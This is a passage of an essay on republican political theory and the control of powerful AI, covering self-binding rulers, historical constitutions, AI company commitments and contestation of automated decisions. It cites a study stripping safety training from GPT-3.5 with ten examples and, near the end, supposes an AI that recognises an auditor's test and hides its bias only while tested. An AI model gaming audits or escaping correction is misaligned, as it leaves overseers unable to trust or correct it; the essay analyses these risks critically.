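A government could instead give each citizen shares directly. Nobody would have to approve a payment every year, and a politician who wanted to take the shares back would have to confiscate property, which constitutions usually make harder than cutting a budget. But a share does not guarantee an income. A company's directors normally decide whether to pay a dividend, and founders often keep most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta with a small fraction of its stock.

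People can also sell shares, and the poorest have the most reason to. In 1992 Russia gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and much of the country's industry soon belonged to a few rich men. Forbidding sales would prevent this, as Harrington's limit on estates would have prevented a few families from buying up the land. But it would also stop owners from selling their shares when they needed money.

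Computing power is closer to Harrington's plough, because its owner can produce something with it. In 2024 Sam Altman suggested that everyone might receive a share of the computing capacity of a future AI model, which they could use, sell or give away. But if the machines were in OpenAI's data centres, OpenAI could switch off a person's share as easily as a founder could stop a payment. A computer at home would be harder to take away, but it would need electricity, a capable model and replacement every few years. Its owner would also have to compete with companies that owned millions of chips. Cooperatives or towns that ran their own data centres could meet these demands better than individuals.

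All these forms of ownership depend on someone to enforce them. In Harrington's theory, small landowners could defend their property because they and their sons made up the army. If machines did the fighting and policing, owners of shares or chips would have no such power, and would keep their property only as long as whoever commanded the machines respected it.

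## Whether a dominant power can bind itself

Whoever controlled powerful AI could promise to respect everyone's property and write the promise into a constitution. Hobbes thought that such a promise could not bind a ruler. In *Of Civill Lawes*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, he argued that a sovereign, meaning whoever makes the law in a state, is not subject to it. The sovereign can repeal any law that troubles him, and someone who can free himself whenever he likes is already free. Nobody can be bound only to himself, because "he that can bind, can release".

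Republicans can accept this reasoning because it is close to their own. Hobbes treats the sovereign as unbound because he can repeal laws, and republicans treat the slave as unfree because of the master's power over him, even if neither the sovereign nor the master ever uses that power. A master who promises not to sell his slave but can take back the promise still has the power to sell him.

Hobbes argued that a sovereign cannot be bound by appointing someone to hold him to his promise, because anyone who could do that would be the real ruler. If another person can dissolve a parliament, he wrote, that person also controls whatever the parliament controls. He thought the sovereign must also appoint the judges, because an independent judge could give the law a new meaning, and then "the Interpreter becomes the Legislator". In a later chapter he added that a judge above the sovereign would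 need another judge above him, and so on without end.

### Giving up options

Hobbes was thinking of rules, which people can repeal, but some acts are irreversible. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, whatever its general later decides. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained that people want to limit themselves like this to make their threats and promises believable. One of his examples is a company's legal "right" to be sued, without which nobody would lend to it.

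An AI company does something similar when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because it permanently gives up the power to cut people off from that model. But burning a bridge binds an army only if it can't build another, and the company can still withhold its next, better model. Similarly, a ruler who melted down his robot soldiers would be bound only until his factories made more.

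People can also bind themselves by enlisting others. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he plugged his sailors' ears with wax and had them tie him to the mast, with orders to pull the ropes tighter if he begged for release. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster compared constitutions to these ropes. He largely withdrew the comparison in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), because people who write constitutions are usually trying to bind someone else, such as their rivals or later generations, and because a society, unlike Ulysses, has no one outside itself to enforce the limits it sets.

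### Limits that suit the ruler

A ruler might keep a limit on his power, even though he could repeal it, because it benefits him. The political theorist Stephen Holmes developed this argument in *Passions and Constraint* (1995), partly from the work of Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century defender of absolute monarchy. Bodin advised kings to keep their contracts, leave punishments to magistrates and listen to assemblies. A king who did so could borrow more cheaply, let others take the blame for harsh sentences, and hear about grievances before they became revolts. Holmes concluded that a limited government can be more powerful than an unlimited one.

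Bodin's king limits himself because he needs help from lenders, magistrates and informants. This kind of need explains why many strong rulers have accepted laws without being good men. It also predicts that they will stop accepting them when they no longer need the help. A ruler whose machines supplied the money, did the officials' work and gathered the information would gain much less from limiting himself.

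### Citizens who resist together

Weingast (1997) argues in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* that officials respect limits when it is in their own interest, which depends on whether citizens can coordinate. Suppose a ruler can seize £3 million a year from either of two groups. Resisting costs each group £1 million, and it works only if both resist. When he attacks one group, the other saves £1 million by standing aside, and he may offer it a share of what he takes. But if each always stands aside and he attacks them equally often, each loses £1.5 million a year on average. If he knows that both would resist any seizure, he doesn't attempt one, and neither group loses anything.

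The groups therefore need to agree in advance on what they will resist. A written constitution can help by giving everyone the same definition of a breach. People enforce its limits because they expect each other to, so it doesn't need a judge above the ruler, which avoids Hobbes's endless series of judges. A limit that protects everyone equally is easier to enforce, because nobody can be persuaded to ignore a breach on the grounds that the limit was only meant for others.

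These arguments suggest four questions to ask about any limit that a power-holder has supposedly accepted:

1. Who can change it? If the holder can do so alone, Hobbes's argument applies.
2. Who can see a breach? People cannot act together against something they haven't noticed.
3. Who can enforce it? Enforcers need the means to act and must not take their orders from the holder.
4. What would a breach cost the holder? If it would cost nothing, only goodwill keeps the limit in place.

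A limit with good answers to all four is an external check of the kind that Pettit requires.

### The French Charter of 1814

When Louis XVIII returned from exile in 1814, he rejected the Senate's draft constitution and issued his own Charter. The preamble presented the Charter as a voluntary gift from the king to his subjects. Under it, he needed the consent of an elected chamber to raise taxes, though fewer than 100,000 men could vote. Article 14 let him issue whatever ordinances the security of the state required.

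His brother, Charles X, used that article in July 1830, after voters had elected a hostile chamber. He dissolved it before it could meet, rewrote the election rules to favour the richest landowners, and banned newspapers from publishing without permission. He had made himself the Charter's interpreter, as Hobbes said a sovereign must, and he read Article 14 as permitting all of this.

The ordinances appeared in the official newspaper, so everyone in Paris learned of them at once. Journalists published a protest in defiance of the ban, crowds built barricades, and some regiments changed sides. Charles lost the city after three days of fighting and abdicated a few days later. His successor, Louis-Philippe, had to accept a revised Charter, which left out the preamble and barred the king from ever suspending the laws.

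Charles lost his throne because of the breach, as Weingast's theory would suggest, but the danger had not stopped him. The threat of being overthrown restrains only rulers who foresee it, and Charles had not expected so much resistance. He had sent many of his best troops to conquer Algiers.

### England after 1688

In 1672 Charles II of England suspended repayment of more than £1 million that he owed to bankers, who had no effective way to make him pay. Later in his reign he drove his opponents, the Whigs, out of town governments with the support of their rivals, the Tories. His brother James II then used similar methods against the Tories. In Weingast's account, this gave both parties a reason to resist together, and James fled in 1688. Parliament offered the throne to William and Mary along with a declaration that kings must not, among other things, suspend laws or raise taxes without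 its consent. Parliament also granted much of the Crown's money for short periods, so monarchs had to keep calling it back.

Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that lenders then began to trust the Crown because it could no longer rewrite its obligations alone. In a passage on PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?*, they observe that the same rules have very different effects depending on whether a sovereign can easily revise them. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to about 3 per cent in the 1730s. At the lower rate, the same tax revenue could pay the interest on more than four times as much debt.

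Critics have challenged the interest-rate evidence. In 1996 Gregory Clark found no sign in the returns on land and private loans that property became more secure after 1688. In 2006 Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and volatile for about forty years, rising with wars, and later fell along with Dutch rates. This makes it hard to attribute most of the fall to the constitution. But the growth in lending still needs an explanation, since few people would have lent so much to Charles II at any interest rate. David Stasavage argues that lenders trusted the government more when the Whigs, whose supporters included many creditors, were in power. If so, the limit on the government held best when the people it protected had influence over the government.

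Parliament bound William, so he did not really bind himself, and Hobbes could say that Parliament had become the new sovereign. This is largely correct, and it mattered to people outside Parliament because most of them had no vote and Parliament could repeal any of its own laws. The American colonists were still in this position after the repeal of the Stamp Act.

### The Chilean junta

Hobbes allowed that a sovereign could be an assembly, but he treated the assembly as a single person. The military junta that seized power in Chile in 1973 suggests that this was a mistake. It consisted of the commanders of the army, navy, air force and national police. In *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* (2002), the political scientist Robert Barros argues that they could bind one another because none of them commanded all the forces. They made laws only by unanimous agreement, which stopped General Augusto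 Pinochet, who led the army and held the presidency, from ruling alone.

In 1980 the junta introduced a constitution that created a Constitutional Tribunal and required a vote in 1988 on whether the junta's candidate should be president for another eight years. The commanders expected to win. But in 1985 the Tribunal ruled that an independent electoral court had to supervise the vote, which meant proper voter registers and opposition observers who could do their own count.

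Pinochet was the candidate, and about 55 per cent of voters rejected him. Before the government admitted the result, the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told reporters that the opposition seemed to have won. By Matthei's account, Pinochet then asked the other commanders to sign a document giving him emergency powers, and they refused. Ignoring them would have risked a split in the armed forces. He left the presidency in 1990 but kept command of the army until 1998.

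Even a dictatorship can therefore have good answers to the four questions, but they may protect only the people who share power. The commanders' rules did nothing for most of the regime's victims. Its agents killed or abducted some 3,000 people, and the courts rejected nearly every petition on behalf of detainees. Ordinary Chileans benefited years later, when a rule the commanders had made for their own purposes gave voters a way to remove one of them.

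### What AI companies have promised

AI companies have accepted several limits on themselves since 2023, and have asked for others.

| Limit | Who can change it | Who can see a breach | Who can enforce it | What a breach would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause | Its board | Mainly its staff | Its board | Reputation and some staff |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees and board together, or a large majority of shareholders | Trustees, if the company informs them | Trustees | Directors' seats |
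| The OpenAI Foundation's control of OpenAI | The boards, after notifying two attorneys general | The Foundation and the attorneys general | The same bodies, and courts | Lawsuits, dismissals or a blocked release |
| White House Accord | The companies and the president | Auditors whom the companies hire | No one | Reputation and political favour |
| Federal law of the kind Amodei proposes | Congress | Outside testers and evaluators | Government and courts | Legal penalties |

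In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training or release of more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the world could become less safe. That may be true, but the company could have foreseen it in 2023. The promise was supposed to matter when it was hard to keep, and the company was free to drop it at that point. Its decision to hold back models in November was voluntary in the same way.

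The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a stronger limit. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they hold a special class of shares that lets them choose some of its directors and, in time, most of them. Existing trustees choose their successors. But when Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, it said a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company intended this as a safeguard in case the experiment failed. It also means that investors could, if nearly all of them agreed, take away the trustees' power to resist them.

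In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's non-profit tested its power over the company by dismissing Sam Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. The directors had an undisputed right to dismiss him, but using it threatened to destroy the organisation they were responsible for, and enforcement is weak when the enforcer would lose more than the offender.

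The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who negotiated the terms of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, do not depend on the company and can sue it. Those terms allow a safety committee of the non-profit to stop a model's release, and they require OpenAI to notify the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance. This arrangement comes closest to what North and Weingast describe, because the company cannot rewrite the terms on its own. However, the committee's members still rely on the company for much of what they know about its models.

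### Auditors and the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page agreement with President Trump. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord calls for four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to check it again, and have an independent committee of the board oversee all three. The Accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

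According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and set minimum standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. There is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

Auditors could make breaches easier to see, particularly if they published their findings. But the companies will choose and pay them, and Stanger argues that a company that creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may look at and for how long. Her example is the Oversight Board that Facebook set up in 2020 to review its decisions about posts, with funding that eventually exceeded $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting or warning the board. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has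 proposed a standards body modelled on Wall Street's industry-funded regulator, and Stanger expects it to have the same weakness.

Financial auditors face a version of this problem, but the law requires audits, sets standards for them and can punish auditors who lie. The Accord has no such legal requirements, standards or penalties, although it mentions that legislation might eventually make sense. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked Trump to publish the government's confidential rules for examining new models, without which the public could not recognise a breach.

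### Asking for a law

In November, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and government control over the pace of development. Anthropic has begun to follow some of these rules voluntarily. For instance, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei hopes to formalise such steps over time.

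Hobbes argued that a sovereign cannot bind itself, because it can repeal its own laws. A company is not the sovereign and cannot repeal laws, so a law it asks for can bind it. Such a law would also remove the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise in February, since its American competitors would have to obey the same rules.

Elster's point that constitution-makers usually bind others applies here. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, and asks whether the industry should be policing itself at all. A leading company might profit from rules that keep rivals from catching up. But a rule can be useful even if its proposer benefits, and the commanders in Chile also acted from self-interest. A better test is whether Congress, after hearing from people with no stake in Anthropic,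 could make the rules stricter than Amodei wants.

Congress has not yet passed the AI regulation Amodei has proposed. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes the reception of his proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. The company's limits remain voluntary, and the government that would enforce a law also has powers that need limiting.

### An AI that refuses its maker's orders

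Perhaps an AI could enforce the limits that a dominant power sets on itself. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to describe how it wants its models to behave, Anthropic observes that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate. It asks Claude to act as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help with such seizures, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people gained it fairly, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold it to account, and whether they are using it openly.

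If such refusals were reliable, automating a government would no longer remove everyone who might say no. But copies of one model are likely to make the same decision. Twenty officials who decided independently would probably include at least one who refused an illegal order, even if each were 90 per cent likely to obey. Twenty copies of a model that was also 90 per cent likely to obey might all obey 90 per cent of the time. Using several models from rival developers would restore some independence.

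A greater difficulty is that whoever trains a model can retrain it. The constitution does not direct Claude to prevent this. If Anthropic's official processes were engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping, but it should not deceive people, sabotage their work, escape, or resist retraining. Anthropic has a good reason for this, because nobody can yet confirm that a model's judgement is sound, and a model with bad judgement that blocked its own correction could be very dangerous. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models and not some that it trains for specialised uses. The constitution is therefore a company policy when judged by who can change it.

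Retraining takes some effort, so the limit does constrain a leader a little. A leader whose AI refused an order would have to involve engineers, and one of them might also refuse or tell a journalist. But the effort can be small. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Later models may be harder to alter, but a developer has far more access to its own models than these researchers had. As AI takes over more engineering, fewer people will need to know when a model is altered.

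Outsiders could make secret retraining harder. A hash is a short code computed from a model's weights, and it changes if anyone edits them. If a court or legislature held the hash of the approved version, its inspectors could check whether the government was running that version, provided they had access to the machines. A law could also require several separate bodies to consent to any change, as the Chilean junta required its commanders to agree. The AI would then help restrain the person in power, but only if those bodies were independent of that person.

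### Limits that nobody can change

The holder of a powerful AI could instead build a system that permanently enforced a set of rules and that nobody, including him, could retrain. This would answer Hobbes, because the holder could not release himself from the rules. Such a system differs from the built-in friendliness that Sparrow and Luck discuss, since the AI would only have to uphold certain rules, such as a ban on cancelling elections.

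Everyone born later would then live under rules they could not change. In *Rights of Man* (1791), Thomas Paine called the wish to govern "beyond the grave" the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies. Two years earlier, Thomas Jefferson had suggested that every constitution should expire after nineteen years, when he calculated that most of the adults who had adopted it would be dead. Human constitutions have never been quite this hard to escape, because people can always stop obeying them, but a sufficiently powerful AI could prevent people from doing so.

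Someone would also have to interpret the rules. A ban on cancelling elections does not settle whether a government may postpone one during an epidemic. If the AI alone could decide such cases, it would become the legislator in Hobbes's sense, and its subjects would have no way to overrule it.

Germany's Basic Law offers a less extreme model. No majority in parliament can amend it to abolish the protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy, but its last article recognises that the German people may one day freely adopt a new constitution. A limit on an AI holder could likewise prevent the holder and the government from changing the rules while leaving the public a slow and difficult way to do so. The public's decision would take effect only if the machines carried it out, and no holder could be trusted to arrange that alone. Other people would have to help design and test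 the procedure while the holder still needed their cooperation.

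## Contesting decisions when one side is far stronger

A limit on power protects people only if they can object effectively when someone breaks it. Republicans call this contestation, which means challenging a decision in a forum that can change it. When a subject writes to a kind ruler about a mistake, he can throw the letter away, so she is only asking a favour unless someone else can overrule him.

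### Authors and editors

In essays from around 2000, Pettit described two ways people can control their government. They act as indirect authors of its laws when they elect the politicians who make them. They also act as editors when they challenge a law or decision and get it changed, much as an editor can send back an article someone else wrote. Courts, ombudsmen (officials who investigate complaints against public bodies), the press and street protests all give people editorial control.

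Elections and the power to contest decisions guard against different mistakes. Parties that compete for votes look for policies people want, so elections make a government less likely to overlook something that would benefit everyone. But a majority can also vote for policies that benefit only itself, so the minority needs somewhere to object where the number of votes doesn't decide the outcome.

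In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, Pettit (2004) argued that elected politicians should not make some decisions directly. A governing party has an interest in drawing electoral boundaries to suit itself, so many countries leave this to a commission. Pettit wanted a similar body for criminal sentencing. In the 1988 US presidential campaign, George Bush attacked Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, over a horrific crime by a prisoner on temporary release. The attack made Dukakis look soft on crime, even though the state's crime figures compared well with those elsewhere. A commission of experts and members of the public could judge the whole policy instead of one case, while parliament kept ultimate control.

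People can have this kind of control without using it. Pettit (2024), in *Dispersing Power within the State*, thinks this standby control matters even more than active control, because officials restrain themselves when they know people could challenge them. Here the weaker side holds the unused power, unlike in the case of a kind master and his slave.

### Three powers of the state

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit distinguishes three powers through which a state could dominate its citizens, and proposes a remedy for each.

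| Power | What the state could do with it | Pettit's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Corralling | Stop people from leaving | A constitutional ban on confining them |
| Discriminatory | Single people out and treat them worse than others in the same position | General, stable laws that people can understand, with independent judges to apply them |
| Discretionary | Impose any laws it likes, as long as they apply to everyone | Elections, scrutiny of appointments, and challenges in the courts, the media and the streets |

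A benevolent ruler who let anyone emigrate and applied every law impartially, but wrote the laws alone, would still have discretionary power.

Pettit uses the tough-luck test to judge whether citizens' share of control is large enough. Suppose a government decides to build a prison next to your house. The decision passes the test if you have good reason to think that it was just bad luck and didn't depend on officials being hostile or indifferent to people like you. Even if some officials dislike your town, the decision still passes if the proper procedure would have chosen the same site. You might also be wrong to feel victimised, just as a timid person can be wrong to fear an equal.

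Bad luck should not keep falling on the same people, however. If one poor district has received every prison, rubbish dump and motorway for thirty years, its residents have good reason to suspect something other than bad luck, even if each decision looked fair at the time. They need a body that can review all the decisions together.

### Offices for ordinary people

The political theorist John McCormick worries instead about who Pettit's editors are likely to be. Judges and commissioners tend to be educated and well off, and taking a government to court costs money. According to Democratic Audit's *Taking democracy seriously demands that we identify and address the danger of oligarchy* (2014), McCormick argues that Pettit is so concerned about the tyranny of the majority that the checks he recommends make his republic strongly "aristocratic".

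McCormick prefers Machiavelli's republicanism and, in *Machiavellian Democracy*, reads the *Discourses* as a book about how common people might control elites. Rome's plebeians had their own officials, the tribunes, who could block the acts of other magistrates. In the openDemocracy interview *Can democrats learn from Machiavelli*, McCormick calls such institutions "affirmative action for common citizens".

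For the United States, McCormick proposes a modern Tribunate of ordinary citizens chosen by lot, excluding the richest households and career politicians. Members would serve a single one-year term. According to *Adrian Vermeule Reviews John P. McCormick's "Machiavellian Democracy"*, the Tribunate could veto one act of Congress, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision each year. It could also call one national referendum and begin impeachment proceedings against one official in each branch of government.

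Earlier republicans had similar ideas. Vergara (2022), in *Republican Constitutionalism*, describes Machiavelli's plan for sixteen popular officials in Florence. They would take turns living in the government's palace to watch how it made decisions, and could appeal against those decisions. In 1793 the Marquis de Condorcet designed a constitution for France with local assemblies of 450 to 900 citizens. Anyone with fifty signatures could ask an assembly to review a law. If enough assemblies agreed and the legislature still refused to act, voters would replace it. These plans would have let people make proposals as well as object to other people's.

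Pettit's 2024 paper defends unelected checks against populists who ask "Who elected them?", though it does not answer McCormick by name. Pettit replies that an election does not reveal a single will of the people. Different electoral rules produce different winners, and a majority may prefer A to B, B to C, and yet C to A. He thinks ordinary people can have considerable power through many channels, including courts, ombudsmen and referendums that citizens start themselves. He also wants limits on campaign finance so that the rich have less influence.

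This is a good answer to someone who wants to abolish independent judges, but McCormick wants to add a body, and nothing in Pettit's theory rules that out. Pettit compares the role of the Roman tribunes to an ombudsman's, but a tribune could stop a magistrate from acting, while a modern ombudsman can usually only recommend a change. If wealthy people dominate the existing channels, a body they cannot join would make citizens' shares of control more equal.

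A Tribunate would have trouble with AI, however. One veto a year over executive orders would do little about an automated agency that made a million decisions a day. The Tribunate's members would also be beginners who had to rely on someone to explain what the agency was doing.

### Resisting a wrong and recognising one

When a powerful body ignores a challenge, the challengers need some way to make it listen. Rome's plebeians are said to have won their tribunes in 494 BC by walking out of the city when it needed them as soldiers. By contrast, Rost describes a case from 2012 in which twelve national parliaments objected to a proposed European regulation on the right to strike. They understood the proposal well but could only force the European Commission to review it, not to drop it. The Commission did withdraw the proposal, but said this was because member governments did not support it.

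People must also be able to tell when someone has wronged them. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it couldn't show that the government was intercepting their communications. Four months later, Edward Snowden's disclosures proved that the government was collecting the phone records of a large company's customers. Some of those customers sued, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised that programme. The records programme was already unlawful before the disclosures, but its targets had no evidence to take to a judge.

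### Rost's argument from comparability

Rost argues that theories of good government all assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens can follow a judge's reasons if they try hard enough, and an expert committee can tell whether a regulator is doing its job. Rost calls this cognitive comparability and thinks nobody noticed the assumption because it had always been true.

Central banks are a good test case, because few people can do what they do. Rost points out that legislators can still check them, because the bank publishes its reasoning, its officials answer questions in public, and legislators can eventually replace its leaders. If the published reasoning is hard to follow, the questioning and the threat of replacement still work. But all three checks depend on somebody outside the bank being able to judge its performance.

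That person need not be an ordinary citizen, or even a legislator. Most legislators could not set interest rates, but they can see whether prices are rising and hire economists who used to work at the bank. The example therefore supports a weaker version of Rost's claim, in which the bank needs competent, independent critics whom citizens have some reason to trust.

People need more than comparable intelligence to contest a decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin defendant objected to the sentencing judge's use of COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely people are to reoffend. The state's supreme court allowed judges to use the program as long as they received warnings about its limits and it did not determine the sentence. The program was simple enough for experts to understand, and later research found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers. But the defendant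 could not examine how it weighed the facts about him because the developer claimed this was a trade secret. A law requiring disclosure could have solved this problem.

Rost therefore distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that people could not follow even if they saw all of it. To examine the second problem, Rost imagines a superintelligence with a limited job, such as checking whether countries are keeping a treaty. It sincerely tries to do the job, and humans have the legal right to suspend or replace it. Even so, publishing its reasoning would not help people who couldn't follow it, and if they questioned it, they couldn't assess its answers. They might not know when to replace it, or might not be able to.

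Checks that rely on the same understanding of an institution's work may fail together. Suppose a bank is subject to three checks, each of which misses one abuse in five. If the checks miss abuses independently of one another, fewer than 1 per cent of abuses will escape all three. But if they all rely on the same understanding of the bank's work, they may miss the same abuses, in which case 20 per cent will escape.

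Someone could object that Rost reaches this conclusion by applying standards designed for humans to a superintelligence. Rost replies that the standards don't condemn everything, since central banks do well on accountability while the sentencing program does badly on legitimacy. This only partly answers the objection, because humans run both the banks and the program. But the people who will live under a superintelligence are also human, so it is reasonable to ask what they could understand and contest.

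The argument is less convincing where checking a result is easier than producing it. A patient who could never have invented a drug can tell that her pain has gone. Rost accepts something like this, and suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge it by its results.

People can also exercise some rights without judging the other side's reasons. A patient can refuse an operation without proving the surgeon wrong, and voters can dismiss a government without explaining why. Rights to refuse could protect people from an AI that would win every argument with them. But these rights would work only if the AI obeyed refusals and had not manipulated people into consenting, so they still depend on people's capacity to resist.

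### AI advocates

Every citizen could have an AI that worked only for her. It could read official decisions, find mistakes in them, draft an appeal and warn her when another system was being used to manipulate her. It could also find other people with the same complaint, which would help them to organise. If her AI were about as capable as the government's, it would restore some of the parity that Rost thinks citizens need to contest decisions.

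People who used an AI advocate to contest a decision would depend on whoever made and maintained it. If the company that supplied a woman's advocate also ran the agency she was complaining about, the advocate might quietly discourage her from appealing. The law could require advocates to be loyal, as it requires lawyers to be, and she could get a second opinion from a rival company's system. But if she couldn't understand the dispute, she would still have to trust one AI system's assessment that another system's decision had wronged her.

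An advocate could not simply take a voter's place in elections. People who lose a vote can accept the result partly because they understand how votes are counted. They would have less reason to accept a decision that millions of advocates had negotiated in a way nobody could follow.

### Auditors with legal access

Outside auditors could examine patterns that no individual can see, such as whether an agency refuses more applications from one district than another. They would need a legal right to inspect records, question staff and run the system on test cases.

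Auditors would mainly restore people's ability to tell when something is wrong. People would depend on the auditors' honesty and on whoever appointed them, so neither the agency nor the company behind it should control their appointment or funding. Companies have that control under the White House Accord. McCormick's Tribunate, a body of citizens chosen by lot, could help because its members would not have to understand a model to choose between competing auditors, demand a second audit or publish a report that officials wanted to suppress.

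Auditors would probably need AI to examine a very capable AI, and if both systems came from the same developer, they might share blind spots.

### A public say in what AI refuses and promotes

Appeals and audits come after someone has set the rules. The public could also help decide in advance what AI systems should refuse to do and what values they should promote, which would give people some control over writing the rules. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether this would be better than leaving the rules to ethics experts. Their example is an AI assistant that won't buy meat because its rules forbid it. They argue that this refusal may coerce the user, and that the coercer is whoever set the rules, not the machine.

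An AI shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat coerces its user only if she has no easy alternative. If she can buy the meat herself or use a different assistant, the refusal restricts her no more than a vegan supermarket does. But if everyone has to shop through the same assistant, its makers have in effect banned meat for her. Steingrüber and Baum therefore think that a choice of differently designed AI systems could prevent much of this coercion, even if experts wrote the rules for each system.

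They also doubt that a public vote would be enough. People disagree so deeply about values that they might agree only on rules too vague to guide an AI. Someone must also choose the voting procedure before anyone can vote, and the losers may reject that choice too. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining public input with expert judgement and preventing any one AI from becoming unavoidable.

Public input is already technically feasible. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. A model trained on the results was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own rules, and showed less social bias. But Anthropic ran the experiment and decided what to do with the results, so the participants were consulted but had no control. If the vote were binding, people would instead depend on the majority,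 and on engineers to carry out its decision faithfully. A minority would still need courts that could strike down a rule aimed at them.

### Spreading capability among many holders

If many people and organisations had AI systems of similar power, they would be better able to understand what any one holder was doing and to resist it. They would still depend on the holders remaining rivals, on the companies that supply the chips, and on nobody using the systems to make weapons. People who would prefer a single secure ruler are most afraid that someone would make such weapons.

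A court, a legislature, a trade union and a newspaper could each have an AI system good enough to examine the government's decisions but without the most dangerous abilities, such as designing a virus. This would restore independent critics of the kind central banks already have. It would do less to restore the capacity to resist, because a newspaper with an excellent AI can expose a lawless government but can't make it obey a court.

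### A refusal of home care

Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, studies AI in public services such as healthcare and argues that the people who develop and deploy these systems can dominate those affected by them. Developers and deployers make the important decisions, it is often unclear who must answer for the results, and wider social arrangements make it hard for others to object. Maas thinks making a system easier to explain would not be enough to change this.

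Suppose a woman with a spinal injury applies for twenty hours of home care a week from an agency that uses AI for nearly all its work. The agency's system scores her need at 38 points, below the threshold of 50, so it rejects her application. The law requires the agency to tell her that a machine made the decision, which facts it used and how she can appeal.

Her AI advocate compares the notice with her records and finds a mistake. The agency believes her daughter lives with her, but the daughter moved out last year. The agency corrects this, which adds 8 points and brings her to 46, but it refuses her again. The woman could have found this mistake herself, since she knows where her daughter lives.

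The advocate then notices that the agency has refused an unusually large number of people in the applicant's district. The applicant appeals to an independent tribunal, which orders the agency to let an auditor test its system. The auditor runs her application again with only the address changed, and her score rises from 46 to 52. Anyone can see from this that she was refused care because of her address, even without understanding how the system works.

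The agency replies that its system is accurate. People in her district have used less home care in the past, so she is likely to use less too. The auditor finds that they used less because there were few carers nearby. The system may well predict use better than any human, but the tribunal has to decide whether the law distributes care by need or by expected use. The statute distributes it by need, so the tribunal rules in her favour.

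The tribunal orders the agency to provide the twenty hours and to repay what she has spent on a private carer since she applied. The agency must also stop letting people's addresses affect its decisions and reconsider its other refusals. Of 3,000 people refused in the district, 240 now qualify, most of whom had never appealed. If parliament thinks this is too expensive, it can raise the threshold for everyone, and people who lose their care can campaign against the change. The woman's first two refusals were worse than the tough luck that someone who narrowly misses the new threshold may have had, even though no official bore her any ill will.

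A more capable system could defeat the auditor's test by recognising it and ignoring the address only while being tested. The auditor could make this harder by hiding test cases among real applications, but might never be sure that it had worked. The tribunal could then check instead whether people with similar injuries were receiving similar care in every district.

The tribunal must also be able to enforce its order. If the agency did not comply, the tribunal could tell the treasury to pay for a carer directly. But if the treasury ran on the same AI as the agency, and the agency's head controlled that AI, the woman would get her care only if he allowed it.
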